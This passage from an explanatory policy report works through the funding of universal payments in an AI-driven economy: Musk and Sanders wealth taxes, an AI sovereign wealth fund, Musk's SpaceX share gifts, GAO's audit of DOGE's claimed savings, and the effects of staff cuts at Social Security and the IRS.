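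Those two rates together would take 67 cents of each dollar, so Musk would need to cash in and leave behind about $3 trillion to pay $2 trillion. The Sanders and Khanna summary put his fortune at $833 billion. Most of it is in shares, and if he keeps them until he dies, only the estate tax applies, which donations to charity would reduce. His prediction could come true if his companies grow several times larger, but the government might wait decades for the money. The $2 trillion would cover only about seven months of $12,000 payments.

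Under the 5% tax, Musk would have owed about $42 billion in the first year. In July, Sanders challenged him to support it if he believes money won't matter by 2036, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Challenges Elon Musk's 'Money Won't Matter' Claim* (2026). The challenge is fair, because someone who expects money to become worthless should not mind losing some of it.

Musk's shares give him more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, and he told The Economist that he wants that control so the company keeps pursuing a colony on Mars, even at the expense of short-term profits. After 15 years, a 5% annual tax would leave a fortune at less than half of what it would otherwise have been, and he would probably have to sell shares to pay it. Congress could let him pay in nonvoting shares instead of cash, which would resemble Sanders's separate proposal for a levy on AI companies' stock.

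## Could public shares in AI companies pay?

If the US government owned half of every leading AI company today, it could pay each adult about $1,000 a year. To pay $1,000 a month, a public wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund that can pay its returns to citizens) would need about $81 trillion, nearly six times what all of those companies are worth. Owning shares is attractive because the payments would grow if the companies did.

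### How a public wealth fund works

A fund owns assets such as shares, bonds and buildings. These earn dividends, interest and rent, and may rise in price. The fund pays out part of this return and keeps the rest to offset inflation. If it earns 6.5% in a typical year and inflation is 2.5%, it can pay out 4% of its value every year and keep its buying power.

The Alaska Permanent Fund is the best-known American example. The state began putting oil revenue into it about 50 years ago, starting with $734,000. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund has grown to $91.9 billion and returned 12.42% in its latest reporting year. It sent the state $3.8 billion, or about 4% of its value.

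Most of that money doesn't reach residents as cash, because the state relies on the fund for about two-thirds of its unrestricted revenue. In October 2026 Alaska began paying nearly 600,000 people a $1,000 dividend plus $200 in energy relief, according to the governor's office (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). The dividends cost about $600 million, less than a sixth of the $3.8 billion the fund sent the state. If Alaska had divided the full amount among those residents, each would have received about $6,300.

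The dividend is also unpredictable. It fell 60%, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Bernie Sanders. The legislature chose this year's amount and could choose a different one next year.

### How large would the fund have to be?

Paying 269 million adults $12,000 each costs $3.2 trillion a year. At a 4% payout, the fund would need about $81 trillion, or $300,000 per adult. Alaska's fund, built from 50 years of oil money in a state with a small population, has about $153,000 for each person who gets a dividend.

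In June 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office valued a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), which implies that the companies were worth about $14 trillion in total.

| What the fund owns | Value | Yearly payment per adult at a 4% payout |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the leading AI companies | $0.7 trillion | $100 |
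| Half of them | $7 trillion | $1,040 |
| All of them | $14 trillion | $2,080 |
| Enough for $1,000 a month | $81 trillion | $12,000 |
| Enough for $3,000 a month | $242 trillion | $36,000 |

The last amount is far more than all the wealth US households owned at the end of 2023.

AI companies may well become much more valuable. If their value grew by 15% a year, for example, half of that value would reach $81 trillion in about 17 years, though $12,000 would buy less by then. But today's share prices already reflect a good deal of expected growth, so investors could be disappointed even if AI transforms the economy.

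The government would also have to acquire the shares. It has no oil windfall to invest, and it already runs a deficit of about $2 trillion. It could borrow to buy shares, but it would keep only the difference between what they earned and what it paid in interest. If it borrowed at 4% and earned 7%, it would need about $108 trillion of shares to clear $3.2 trillion a year, and its new debt would be more than two and a half times today's federal debt. Purchases on that scale would also push up share prices and interest rates. A large fund would therefore need the present owners to give up shares without payment.

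### OpenAI's proposal and Altman's change of view

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on April 6, 2026, eleven days before Musk's post about checks. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares now, a stake in growth from AI. According to the proposal as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest for the long term in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens.

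Holding shares in both AI developers and the companies that use AI is sensible. If developers compete hard and AI becomes cheap, much of the profit may go to the hospitals, banks and factories that use it, and a fund that owned only the developers would miss that profit.

OpenAI did not say how the fund would get its first assets, leaving that for governments and the companies to settle. A donation by the companies would have to be very large to matter, since even 5% of their shares would pay each adult only about $100 a year. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and Sam Altman told Axios they were a starting point rather than a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI followed up in August with grants to 14 projects led by independent organizations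 (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

Altman used to favor regular cash payments and helped fund a trial that gave people $1,000 a month for three years. By 2026 he preferred "collective ownership" of computing power or shares. He had already proposed a version of this in a 2021 essay, in which large companies would give a national fund 2.5% of their value in shares every year and the fund would make payments to every adult. The main change is that he has lost confidence in paying a fixed amount.

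He has a point about fixed payments. If the economy doubles, a $12,000 check is still $12,000 unless Congress raises it, while someone who owns a share of the economy should have about twice as much. But shares can also lose value, and people who have lost their wages would be hurt most by a bad year. A fund can reduce these swings by basing each payment on its average value over several years. A share of computing power would be harder to live on, because its owner would have to find a buyer every month and the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall as chips improve.

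### Sanders's levy of half the stock

OpenAI left open who would pay. Under the bill Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, the AI companies' shareholders would pay. Each large AI company would issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so each existing share would represent half as much of the business as before. Founders would lose the most, but pension funds and employees paid partly in stock would lose too.

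The levy would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI hardware, advanced robotics or the largest AI models. Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part, as Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. That is very little time for a company like Google, which uses AI in almost everything it sells.

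Collecting half of a company in shares doesn't require valuing it, which avoids one problem with a wealth tax. The fund would still need valuations to decide how much to pay out, because Sanders set the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's average value. A $7 trillion fund would pay out $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each resident, including children.

The source of the $350 billion in cash is less clear. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the fund would depend mainly on dividends. The other shareholders would get the same dividend on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, about a sixth of all US corporate profits before tax. Many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends because they are spending heavily on data centers. The fund could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but the companies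 would then have less to invest. It could also choose to sell shares, which would shrink the public's stake each year.

The checks would shrink if AI companies lost value, because the fund would own half of the companies. Sanders's office argues that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government", which is misleading even though the government would not have to cover the losses. SpaceX's stock fell by about 13% in five weeks in the fall of 2026, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*. If all the fund's shares fell that much and stayed there, the payment would drop from about $1,020 to about $890.

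The bill would also discourage new investment, because a company that later sold new shares would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it in private hands, and it sells $10 billion of new shares. The company is now worth $110 billion, but the new investors and the fund each receive $10 billion of that in new shares. The earlier shares are left with $90 billion, so raising $10 billion has cut the value of the private owners' half from $50 billion to $45 billion. Many companies would borrow instead, or build less.

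On the other hand, the levy would collect far more of AI's profits than any tax discussed so far. The government already takes an effective 14.5% of corporate profits in tax. If it also owned half of the rest, its total share would be about 57%. Under Aran Nayebi's cost assumptions, owners of AI would then have to earn about 48% of GDP for the public's share to fund $12,000 per adult, compared with an impossible 190% under today's tax alone. Even 48% is a huge share, but it is conceivable in the future Musk describes.

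Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, objects that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. It buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and can sue or prosecute them. This is a serious problem because a safety rule that delayed a profitable product would also reduce everyone's check. Sanders wants the fund to have influence and says the public must be able to slow AI down. His bill would give the fund's votes to a seven-member commission charged with promoting worker welfare and public safety, among other goals. The fund's representatives on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit. The commission might therefore reasonably choose to regulate well and earn less, which would make the fund a poor way to pay for a high income.

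DeHaven also points out that Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from resources they already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders replies, in effect, that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from the books, art, code and conversations of hundreds of millions of people. That is a decent argument for giving the public something, but it doesn't show that the right share is half, since the systems also required chips, electricity and engineers, which the companies paid for. The companies would almost certainly argue in court that the levy takes property without compensation.

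### Musk's reply on government stakes

Support for government stakes in companies extends beyond the left. Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and his administration has since taken stakes in steel, rare earth and chip companies. But DeHaven notes that there is still no formal fund and that an executive order can't create one.

In his bill, Sanders lists Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic as industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund, and quotes Musk's April post as evidence. But Musk had asked for checks and had not mentioned a fund. On June 20, two days after the bill came out, Musk said in an exchange about Vice President JD Vance's remarks on government stakes in AI companies that it would be better for the Treasury to send people money directly.

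Musk's reason was again that fast-growing output would prevent inflation. That suggests checks would do no harm, but it doesn't explain why they would be better than shares, which wouldn't require the government to create any money. The American Bazaar notes that he offered no framework, funding mechanism or timeline.

Checks would suit Musk better than Sanders's levy, though he didn't give that as a reason. He controls about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets. Sanders's fund would receive half of every class of stock, so Musk's share of the votes in the AI business would fall to about 41% and he would lose control of it. Checks funded with newly created money would cost him almost nothing, because he keeps so little of his fortune in cash.

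### SpaceX shares for every child

Four months later, on October 19, 2026, Musk promised that in 2027 he would give every American child one share of SpaceX, the "first of many". *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026) valued the gift at about $10.8 billion, roughly 1% of Musk's SpaceX holdings. That is $150 for each of 72 million children.

Musk doubled the promise on November 25. SpaceX would give one share to every active Trump Account, and he would give another. Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025, are tax-favored investment accounts for children. SpaceX stock closed at $127.44 that day, so two shares were worth about $255 per child. The total for nearly 70 million accounts comes to almost $18 billion, according to *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026).

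Musk would bear about $13 billion of that cost. He has promised $8.9 billion from his own holdings, and SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, also $8.9 billion, which reduces every existing shareholder's stake by about 0.5%. Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, so he bears about $4 billion of SpaceX's half and the other shareholders bear the rest. He gives up almost no control, because the new shares carry little voting power.

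Several things were still unsettled in early December:

- SpaceX had not said which accounts count as active. The Treasury opened more than 60 million of them automatically, and many parents have not claimed their child's. By December 1 only about 27 million accounts held any money, as Tronco (2026) reports in *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts*. If only those qualified, the gift would be worth about $6.9 billion.
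- Musk can't transfer his own shares until June 2027, when an agreement not to sell or give away SpaceX stock expires. Nobody knows what they will be worth by then.
- On Thanksgiving he wrote that he would donate another share to every child "every year". Neither he nor SpaceX has explained how that would work.

The gift is a small investment for children and does nothing for an adult who has lost a job. Families generally can't sell the shares for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first. At a 4% payout, $255 would produce about $10 a year. A child who received one share a year for 18 years would have shares worth about $2,300 at the November price, though they could be worth far more by then if SpaceX does well.

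Musk also could not fund a universal income by giving away more of his shares. His whole stake, about 6.1 billion shares, would be worth about $2,900 per person if divided among all adults. That is less than three months of payments at $12,000 a year, and he could give it away only once.

Zucman was responding to the October promise when he called for Musk to pay more tax. Americans "don't need billionaires making grand promises of generosity", he told Common Dreams. Musk does not appear to have answered him directly. He argued for the gift in a post the same month, writing that giving shares "directly to the people is the way".

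The gift's one clear advantage over a tax is that it doesn't have to wait for Congress. But Zucman is right that it is no substitute, because Musk decides how much to give and who gets it, and he can stop whenever he likes. The gift is also much smaller than the wealth tax that Sanders and Khanna propose. Giving every child one share a year would use a little over 1% of his SpaceX stake annually, while the tax would take 5% of everything he owns.

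## How much did DOGE save?

The government could also fund checks by cutting other spending, as Musk tried to do at DOGE. DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, about a tenth of his first target. That wouldn't cover one month of $1,000 checks for every adult. The real savings are probably well below $215 billion, though nobody knows by how much. Federal spending rose in both fiscal 2025 and 2026.

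### From $2 trillion to $150 billion

Musk named his first target for spending cuts at a Trump rally in New York's Madison Square Garden (Wingrove, 2024, *Musk says he can cut $2 trillion from budget at Trump rally*). Howard Lutnick, a financier who later became commerce secretary, asked him on stage how much he could "rip out of" the budget. Musk replied, "Well, I think we can do at least $2 trillion, yeah", according to NDTV. That was nearly a third of federal spending that year.

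Bloomberg Government's *Musk Wants $2 Trillion Cut From US Budget* (2024) pointed out the next day that $2 trillion is more than Congress spends each year on running every agency, including the military. Even closing them all would not have met Musk's target without cuts to benefits such as Social Security and Medicare.

Musk soon lowered his $2 trillion target. He called that figure the best case and said half of it would be "an epic outcome" (Luhby's *Elon Musk now has a new, lower target number* (2025)). Three months later he told Trump's cabinet to expect savings of $150 billion in fiscal 2026 "from reduction of waste and fraud" (TRT World's *Elon Musk says DOGE will save Trump admin $150B in 2026* (2025)).

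| Date | Occasion | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 27, 2024 | Trump rally | At least $2 trillion |
| January 8, 2025 | Interview streamed on X | $1 trillion, or $2 trillion at best |
| April 10, 2025 | Cabinet meeting | $150 billion in fiscal 2026 |
| January 1, 2026 | Last update of DOGE's website | $215 billion claimed so far |

The $215 billion figure doesn't show that DOGE beat its final target of $150 billion, because the target was for a single year and the $215 billion is a running total that includes money agencies would have spent over many years. Musk's own estimate in December 2025 was $200 billion in "zombie payments", such as fraudulent unemployment claims and payments on canceled contracts (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘No, we didn’t’*).

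### How DOGE counted savings on a contract

DOGE listed its canceled contracts, grants and leases on a web page it called the Wall of Receipts. DOGE said it calculated the savings from each contract as the total value minus the amount the agency had already obligated, or legally committed to spend. Total value means the contract's ceiling, the most the agency could spend if it used every option.

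Suppose an agency cancels a contract with a ceiling of $100 million after obligating $40 million. The formula gives a saving of $60 million, which is correct only if the agency would have spent the whole $60 million and now buys nothing in its place. If it would have spent only another $20 million, it saves at most $20 million, minus whatever it owes the contractor for ending the work early.

An agency can also lower the ceiling and keep the contract, which is like lowering the limit on a credit card. If the new ceiling is $70 million and the agency was only going to spend $65 million, it saves nothing. It can also raise the ceiling later.

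One of DOGE's largest claims was of this kind. The Air Force has a ten-year contract to modernize computer networks at more than 187 locations, and it cut the contract's ceiling from $12.5 billion to $8.75 billion. DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings, $250 million more than the cut, and Air Force contracting officials could not explain the difference. An official who had helped plan the contract said the Air Force could ask to raise the new ceiling if spending approached it, and would probably get approval.

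In another case, the Air Force cut more than $28 million from a contract to modernize financial management at a defense security agency. DOGE still counted the cut as savings, even though the Air Force then extended the contract by six months and gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, for the same work.

Some early mistakes were simpler. In February 2025, the largest saving on DOGE's list was $8 billion from a contract worth $8 million. The contract was with an office of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whose entire annual budget was about $9 billion, as Fortune (2025) noted.

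### The GAO audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published its review of the Wall of Receipts on August 6, 2026, at the request of two Democratic senators, Gary Peters and Richard Blumenthal. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) covers the $110 billion that DOGE attributed to contracts, grants and leases, but not the other $105 billion of the claimed total.

The auditors first tried to find every item in the government's own records of contracts, grants and leases. They then tried to reproduce DOGE's figures, using its stated formula and several others, and closely examined a small sample of contracts. DOGE did not answer their questions. It had removed the contract numbers for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), but GAO had downloaded them beforehand and could trace about half of those contracts.

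| | Number listed | Savings claimed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13,476 | $61.0 billion | No termination on record for $27.4 billion |
| Grants | 15,887 | $49.2 billion | No way to verify how DOGE calculated $47.3 billion |
| Leases | 264 | $113 million | The listed savings add up to only $53.5 million |

DOGE reported every contract on the list as terminated. GAO found that agencies had fully or partly terminated contracts that accounted for 43% of the claimed savings, or about $26 billion. Another 45%, or $27.4 billion, came from contracts with no termination on record, and GAO could not trace the rest. The $27.4 billion may be somewhat too high, because USAID lost so many staff that nobody recorded some of its terminations. Leaving out USAID's contracts lowers the figure to about $24 billion.

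DOGE used its own formula for only $16.8 billion of the contract savings. For another $24.3 billion, GAO could identify the contracts but could not work out how DOGE calculated the savings.

The clearest error was a claimed $1.7 billion saving on a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities. DOGE first picked the contract for termination, but agreed to leave it alone after defense officials explained what the work involved. The agency did not cut the contract's scope, value or funding, but the $1.7 billion stayed on the Wall of Receipts.

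GAO examined 21 defense and health contracts on which DOGE claimed $7.5 billion in savings, and found that agencies had deobligated (released from earlier commitments) $77.8 million. Nearly two-thirds of that came from the four contracts on which DOGE had claimed no savings. On the other 17, agencies released about $28 million, or 37 cents for every $100 claimed. The sample is too small to represent DOGE's whole list, and GAO deliberately included many of the largest claims. Some of the lower contract ceilings may also prevent future spending, which GAO calls "cost avoidance" and does not yet count as savings.

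The grants were harder to check. DOGE said it calculated savings by subtracting the amount obligated from each grant's total value, but the public database of federal spending doesn't give total values for individual grants. More than half of the claimed grant savings came from grants that GAO could not identify in the database. GAO tried three other formulas on the remaining grants and matched DOGE's figures for only 4% of the claimed grant savings, leaving 96% unverified. The health department sent documents on its sampled grants, but a technical problem delayed them until June 2026, too late for a full analysis. GAO's first look suggested that they would not change the result.

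GAO could check the leases most thoroughly because the General Services Administration, which rents office space for other agencies, keeps detailed records. It had started ending 108 of the 264 leases before DOGE existed. DOGE also counted 44 leases whose terminations the government had since called off. After correcting these and other errors, GAO put the savings at $31.8 million before subtracting moving costs, less than a third of the $113 million claimed. In one case, an agency changed its mind but the building's owner refused to withdraw the termination, so the government had to sign a new lease that cost over $1.5 million a year more. These errors hardly affect the total, because leases made up only 0.1% of the $110 billion.

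GAO recommended that the Wall of Receipts prominently display its known limitations. By then DOGE's temporary organization had expired, and the White House office that housed it did not comment.

### Unverifiable does not mean zero

GAO wrote that it could not determine from the available data whether the reported contract and grant savings were too high or too low. Some of the $47.3 billion in unverified grant savings is surely real, because an agency that ends a grant halfway through normally stops paying, apart from closing costs.

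Peters and Blumenthal went further than the auditors, calling the savings "severely overstated" in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters & Blumenthal Release GAO Report Finding DOGE Misled Americans*. That is true of the leases and several large contracts, but GAO did not establish it for the grants. Peters's claim that DOGE "took credit for work already underway, and refused to show its work" is better supported (Freking 2026, *DOGE seems to have hallucinated government savings*).

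A COVID-19 testing contract still had $50 million in unused funds when the agency partly terminated it in the spring of 2025. Congress later rescinded nearly all of that money, but DOGE claimed no savings from it. The contract was about to expire anyway, so the money might well have gone unspent without DOGE.

An agency that frees up money from one contract can often spend it on another, unless Congress rescinds the money. In July 2025 Congress rescinded about $9 billion, mostly in foreign aid. That total is 4% of the savings DOGE claimed.

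The $105 billion that GAO did not review is even harder to assess. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that it includes workforce reductions, program changes and "regulatory savings". Looser rules may save businesses money without saving the government any. DOGE also counted lower interest costs, which are real only to the extent that its other savings reduced borrowing.

### Workforce savings and the cost of the cuts

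The highest estimate of DOGE's savings is its own, $215 billion. Huyer and Lynch (2026), in *Making Government Lean Again*, accept that figure, which they put at roughly $1,335 per taxpayer, and argue that DOGE also encouraged states and cities to cut waste. The Washington Times (2026) defended DOGE more cautiously, reporting that it fell far short of $1 trillion but did identify billions in wasteful spending and shrink a "bloated" federal workforce.

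The strongest case for DOGE's savings is its job cuts, because the government saves a salary every year that a job stays empty. The cuts had affected about 260,000 workers by April 2025. The government spends roughly $270 billion a year on pay and benefits for about 2.3 million civilian employees, or $117,000 each. If all 260,000 jobs stayed empty and the government paid nobody else to do the work, it would save about $30 billion a year, or $300 billion over a decade. This estimate is generous, since agencies have rehired some people and can hire contractors to replace others. The yearly savings would also be only 0.4% of federal spending.

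The savings started slowly. Many workers accepted an offer to resign and stay on full pay until September 30, 2025, so the government paid them for months while they did no work.

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, estimated that the cuts would cost taxpayers $135 billion in fiscal 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *DOGE’s mass federal workforce cuts may cost taxpayers $135 billion*). The estimate includes paid leave, rehiring workers whom agencies had fired by mistake, and lost productivity.

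The $135 billion estimate is rough and looks too high. It equals half of the government's yearly civilian pay bill, as if employees had wasted half their working hours. Lost productivity is also different from lost cash. If a claim takes twice as long to process, the public is worse off, but the Treasury pays the same salary. Still, DOGE subtracted no such costs from its total. The estimate also leaves out any taxes that went uncollected because the IRS had fewer staff.

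### Why total spending still rose

Federal spending rose from $6.74 trillion in fiscal 2024 to $7.40 trillion in fiscal 2026. DOGE had little effect on these totals because most of the money goes to benefits, defense and interest. The Treasury Department's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) shows where the money went in the first ten months of fiscal 2026.

| | October 2025 to July 2026 | Share of spending |
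|---|---|---|
| Social Security | $1,384 billion | 22% |
| Medicare | $955 billion | 15% |
| Net interest | $931 billion | 15% |
| Other health, mainly Medicaid | $845 billion | 13% |
| Defense | $804 billion | 13% |
| Income security, such as food stamps | $608 billion | 10% |
| Veterans | $361 billion | 6% |
| Everything else | $397 billion | 6% |

Everything in the last row would come to nearly $480 billion over a full year. Cutting all of it, including highways, air traffic control and the federal courts, would have achieved less than a quarter of Musk's first target.

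Social Security spending rose by $121 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Payments rise with prices, and more people were retired. Interest on the public debt rose by $79 billion, Medicare by $77 billion after adjusting for the timing of payments, and Medicaid by $51 billion. Even defense spending, where DOGE claimed billions in savings from contracts, rose by $37 billion.

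The Department of Education's spending fell by $233 billion, mostly because the expected cost of student loans changed. A law that Congress passed in July 2025 accounted for $131 billion of that change. When Congress changes the terms of existing loans, the government records the whole expected effect at once, including payments decades away. Much of the rest of the drop came from the end of pandemic aid to schools.

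That one-time $131 billion reduction in 2025 also inflated the next year's increase. Spending rose by $386 billion in fiscal 2026, but would otherwise have risen by about $255 billion. Interest was again a large part of the increase, with the gross cost of servicing the debt up $144 billion, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026).

The budget totals offer some evidence that DOGE reduced spending. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, total spending was $172 billion higher than a year earlier, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026). Social Security, Medicare and net interest alone rose by $198 billion, so spending on everything else fell by about $26 billion. A smaller workforce and canceled grants probably contributed to that drop, as did the government shutdown in fall 2025, which was not part of DOGE's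 cuts.

But spending commitments for contracts and grants, which DOGE targeted, rose in its first year. GAO reports that agencies obligated $793 billion for contracts in fiscal 2025, up from $756 billion the year before, and $1,242 billion for grants, up from $1,210 billion. Part of fiscal 2025 came before DOGE, and grants include Medicaid payments to states, which DOGE did not control. Still, if agencies had saved most of the money from canceled contracts, total contract spending should have grown more slowly or fallen.

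According to Rogelberg's 2026 article, a DOGE staff member conceded in a lawsuit that the group had not reduced the deficit. The deficit fell by $41 billion in fiscal 2025, but only because revenue grew faster than spending, partly due to $118 billion in additional tariffs and other customs duties. It then rose by $217 billion in fiscal 2026.

DOGE may still have saved money, because spending might have risen even more without it. A saving of $30 billion a year would be easy to miss in a budget that grows by several hundred billion, but a saving of $1 trillion a year would be hard to miss.

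### The DOGE dividend and the cost of checks

The "DOGE Dividend" would have given Americans 20% of DOGE's savings and put another 20% toward reducing the debt, according to *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026). Trump said in February 2025 that he was considering the plan, but it never became law. A fifth of the original $2 trillion target is $400 billion, or $5,000 for each of 80 million tax-paying households. A fifth of the $215 billion that DOGE finally claimed is $43 billion, or about $540 per household.

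The dividend would also have offset some of the benefit of the cuts. Because the government runs a deficit, spending less reduces its borrowing, and a $43 billion dividend would have added $43 billion back. Households that owed no federal income tax, which include many of the poorest, would have received nothing.

Paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost $269 billion a month. This table shows how long DOGE's savings could cover that if the government used all of the savings rather than a fifth.

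| Savings | Dividend per tax-paying household | Time it would fund $12,000 per adult |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion (first target) | $5,000 | 7.4 months |
| $1 trillion (second target) | $2,500 | 3.7 months |
| $215 billion (total claimed) | $540 | 24 days |
| $110 billion (the part GAO examined) | $280 | 12 days |
| $26 billion (contracts with a termination on record) | $70 | 3 days |

The whole $215 billion would cover payments of $36,000 a year to every adult for eight days. Most of it could be spent only once, because canceling a contract saves only the money in that contract. The workforce cuts would save $30 billion every year, but that is about $110 per adult.

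Even if Musk had cut $2 trillion every year, the money would have covered only 62% of the $12,000 payments. The government would have had to raise the other $1.2 trillion elsewhere, and its deficit would have stayed the same.

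## What did DOGE's cuts do to benefits and tax collection?

DOGE cut the staff who process benefits and collect taxes, but it did not cut anyone's Social Security benefit. A universal payment would depend on both kinds of staff. Routine payments mostly still went out on time, but people with a problem often struggled to get help. The loss of tax auditors may cost the government more than all of DOGE's job cuts save. The end of most American foreign aid has probably caused many deaths, though the estimates in the millions are uncertain.

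DOGE's role is hard to separate from that of the rest of the administration. Trump's executive orders started the staffing cuts, agencies carried them out, and the cuts continued after Musk left.

### Social Security

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays about 70 million people every month. The law sets how much they get, and benefits rose by 2.8% in January 2026 to keep up with prices. The agency's staff fell by 13%, from 57,384 in January 2025 to 49,683 in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

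*Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that favors stronger public benefits, reports that the Social Security Administration had its fewest employees since 1967, when it served 52 million fewer people. Those who left included nearly 1,800 specialists who help people apply for benefits. The agency hired fewer than 100 people in 2025.

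SSA also cut its ten regional offices to four. It said it was not permanently closing local offices, but some had so few staff that they closed for hours, and a few for weeks or months. In March 2025 it announced that many people would have to prove their identity online or in person instead of by phone, then dropped most of the plan a month later.

In fiscal 2025, phone waits peaked in January, before most of these employees left. *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by SSA's inspector general, found that callers who stayed on the line waited an average of 1 hour 40 minutes that month. A new law had just changed the benefits of more than 3 million people, and many of them were calling. By September the wait was 19 minutes. A new phone system, which SSA had adopted before DOGE existed, helped a lot. Starting in July, SSA also moved about 1,000 local office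 employees to the phones each day, which helped a lot too.

SSA's preferred figure for September was even better, at 7 minutes, but it counts everyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes, when they actually waited about an hour. Around 25 million calls that year ended without the caller getting any service. AlterNet's *Watchdog says they know why Trump fired key personnel at Social Security* relays a Washington Post report that someone altered the audit before its release to make the waits look better. That is a reason to distrust the audit's favorable summary more than its less flattering detailed waiting times.

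The Social Security Administration has published figures up to April 2026. Each column covers October to April.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the national number that SSA answered | 55% | 48% | 75% |
| Average wait on that number, by SSA's measure | 34 minutes | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Average wait in a local office | 30 minutes | 23 minutes | 21 minutes |
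| Callers to local offices who reached an employee | 14.7 million | 15.3 million | 11.8 million |
| Time to decide a new disability claim | 230 days | 232 days | 195 days |

These numbers don't fit the claim that the cuts wrecked Social Security, and disability decisions got much faster. But some of the waiting has shifted to the time before an appointment, which the table doesn't show. Local offices handled 5.6 million visits by appointment in the 2026 period, up from under 1 million two years before, and a short wait in the lobby can follow weeks of waiting for the appointment. In August 2025, more than half of retirees and bereaved relatives waited over a month for an appointment, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

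SSA also lost 13% of the judges who hear appeals from people it has refused disability benefits. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of cases waiting for a hearing rose by more than 73,000, to nearly 344,000. The average time to process a hearing still fell, from 285 days to 266, but a growing backlog tends to lengthen waits later.

SSA identified more than $800 million in savings and avoided costs for fiscal 2025, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security Administration Faces Turmoil After 8,000+ Staff Cuts and Reporting Changes*. That is about 0.05% of what Social Security pays out in a year.

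### Did the cuts remove fraud?

The administration argued that DOGE would root out "waste, fraud and abuse", according to NOTUS's *2026 Tax Season ‘Largely Successful’ Despite DOGE Cuts, Watchdog Finds* (2026). In spring 2025, Vice President JD Vance claimed that 40% of people calling Social Security "are actually committing fraud", as quoted in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administrative issues at the Social Security Administration* (2026). He had reversed a statistic from SSA, which had said that about 40% of one type of fraud, in which criminals redirect someone's benefits to another bank account, involved a phone call.

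Vance also spoke of 150-year-olds collecting benefits. In 2023, SSA's inspector general found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death, but almost none of them were receiving payments.

The inspector general did find real waste, though. SSA made about $72 billion in improper payments from fiscal 2015 to 2022, mostly overpayments. That was less than 1% of all benefits, but it averaged about $9 billion a year, far more than SSA claims to have saved. Employees usually have to check people's records to catch such errors, so cutting staff is a poor way to reduce them.

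The administration can point to one good result. SSA's figures show that the potential savings from audit recommendations it had not yet carried out fell from $18 billion in fiscal 2024 to $2 billion in April 2026. Carrying out a recommendation doesn't guarantee the full saving, but it was a more promising approach than most of what DOGE did. The government could have saved more than $175 billion by following the recommendations of 19 inspectors general whom Trump fired, according to a report by Senator Gary Peters that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee cites. DOGE claimed to have saved more than that, but GAO could not verify most of the savings it checked.

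### The IRS

The IRS lost a larger share of its staff than SSA did. It had about 102,000 employees before the 2025 tax season and roughly 74,000 a year later. The *Snapshot Report* (2026) from TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, counts 31,273 departures by January 2026, partly offset by about 2,000 hires. A third of the revenue agents, who audit people and businesses, left.

Most of them took the offer to resign with several months' pay. The IRS also sent termination notices to 7,315 employees on probation, but after court challenges it reinstated those who had not resigned or taken an offer. About 2,800 were back at work by January. Courts blocked two later rounds of layoffs.

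The 2026 tax season went better than many people expected. The IRS processed about 139 million returns and sent more than 90 million refunds, almost all electronically. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026), Erin Collins, who represents taxpayers inside the IRS as the National Taxpayer Advocate, gives much of the credit to better computer systems.

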